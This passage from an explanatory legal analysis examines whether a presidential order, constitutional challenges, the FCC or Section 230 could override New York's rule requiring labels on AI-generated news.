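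That makes it only a possible target. Only Congress, or a federal agency using power that Congress has given it, can override a state statute, so a president can't do it by executive order. The task force would have to find a legal ground for a challenge and persuade a judge.

The First Amendment is the stronger ground for a challenge. Publishers could sue on that ground themselves, and the Justice Department might file a brief in support. A challenger could also argue that New York is regulating interstate commerce, because the rule covers anything "accessible" in the state, including a site run from Ohio. That argument is hard to win because in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all of that pork came from other states.

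The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considers onerous, which puts pressure on the governor rather than the courts. It called for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. A standard for what developers disclose about their models would not obviously conflict with a label on a news article, and the commission has no general authority over newspapers.

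Neither Congress nor any federal agency seems to have overridden state AI label rules since then. In October 2026 Purnell was still warning of a patchwork of state rules, which a general federal ban on such rules would have prevented. Despite the order, New York's advertising law took effect on schedule on 9 June, as the Associated Press' *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026) reported.

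Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 could limit the label rule more than the president's order could. It prevents states from treating a website as the publisher of material that someone else supplied, and it defeated California's AB 2655. YouTube could use it if New York tried to make the platform label its users' AI-written news. The Buffalo station that unknowingly bought an AI-written hurricane report could perhaps use it too, if it posted the agency's text on its website unchanged. Section 230 wouldn't cover the same report on air, because the law applies only online.
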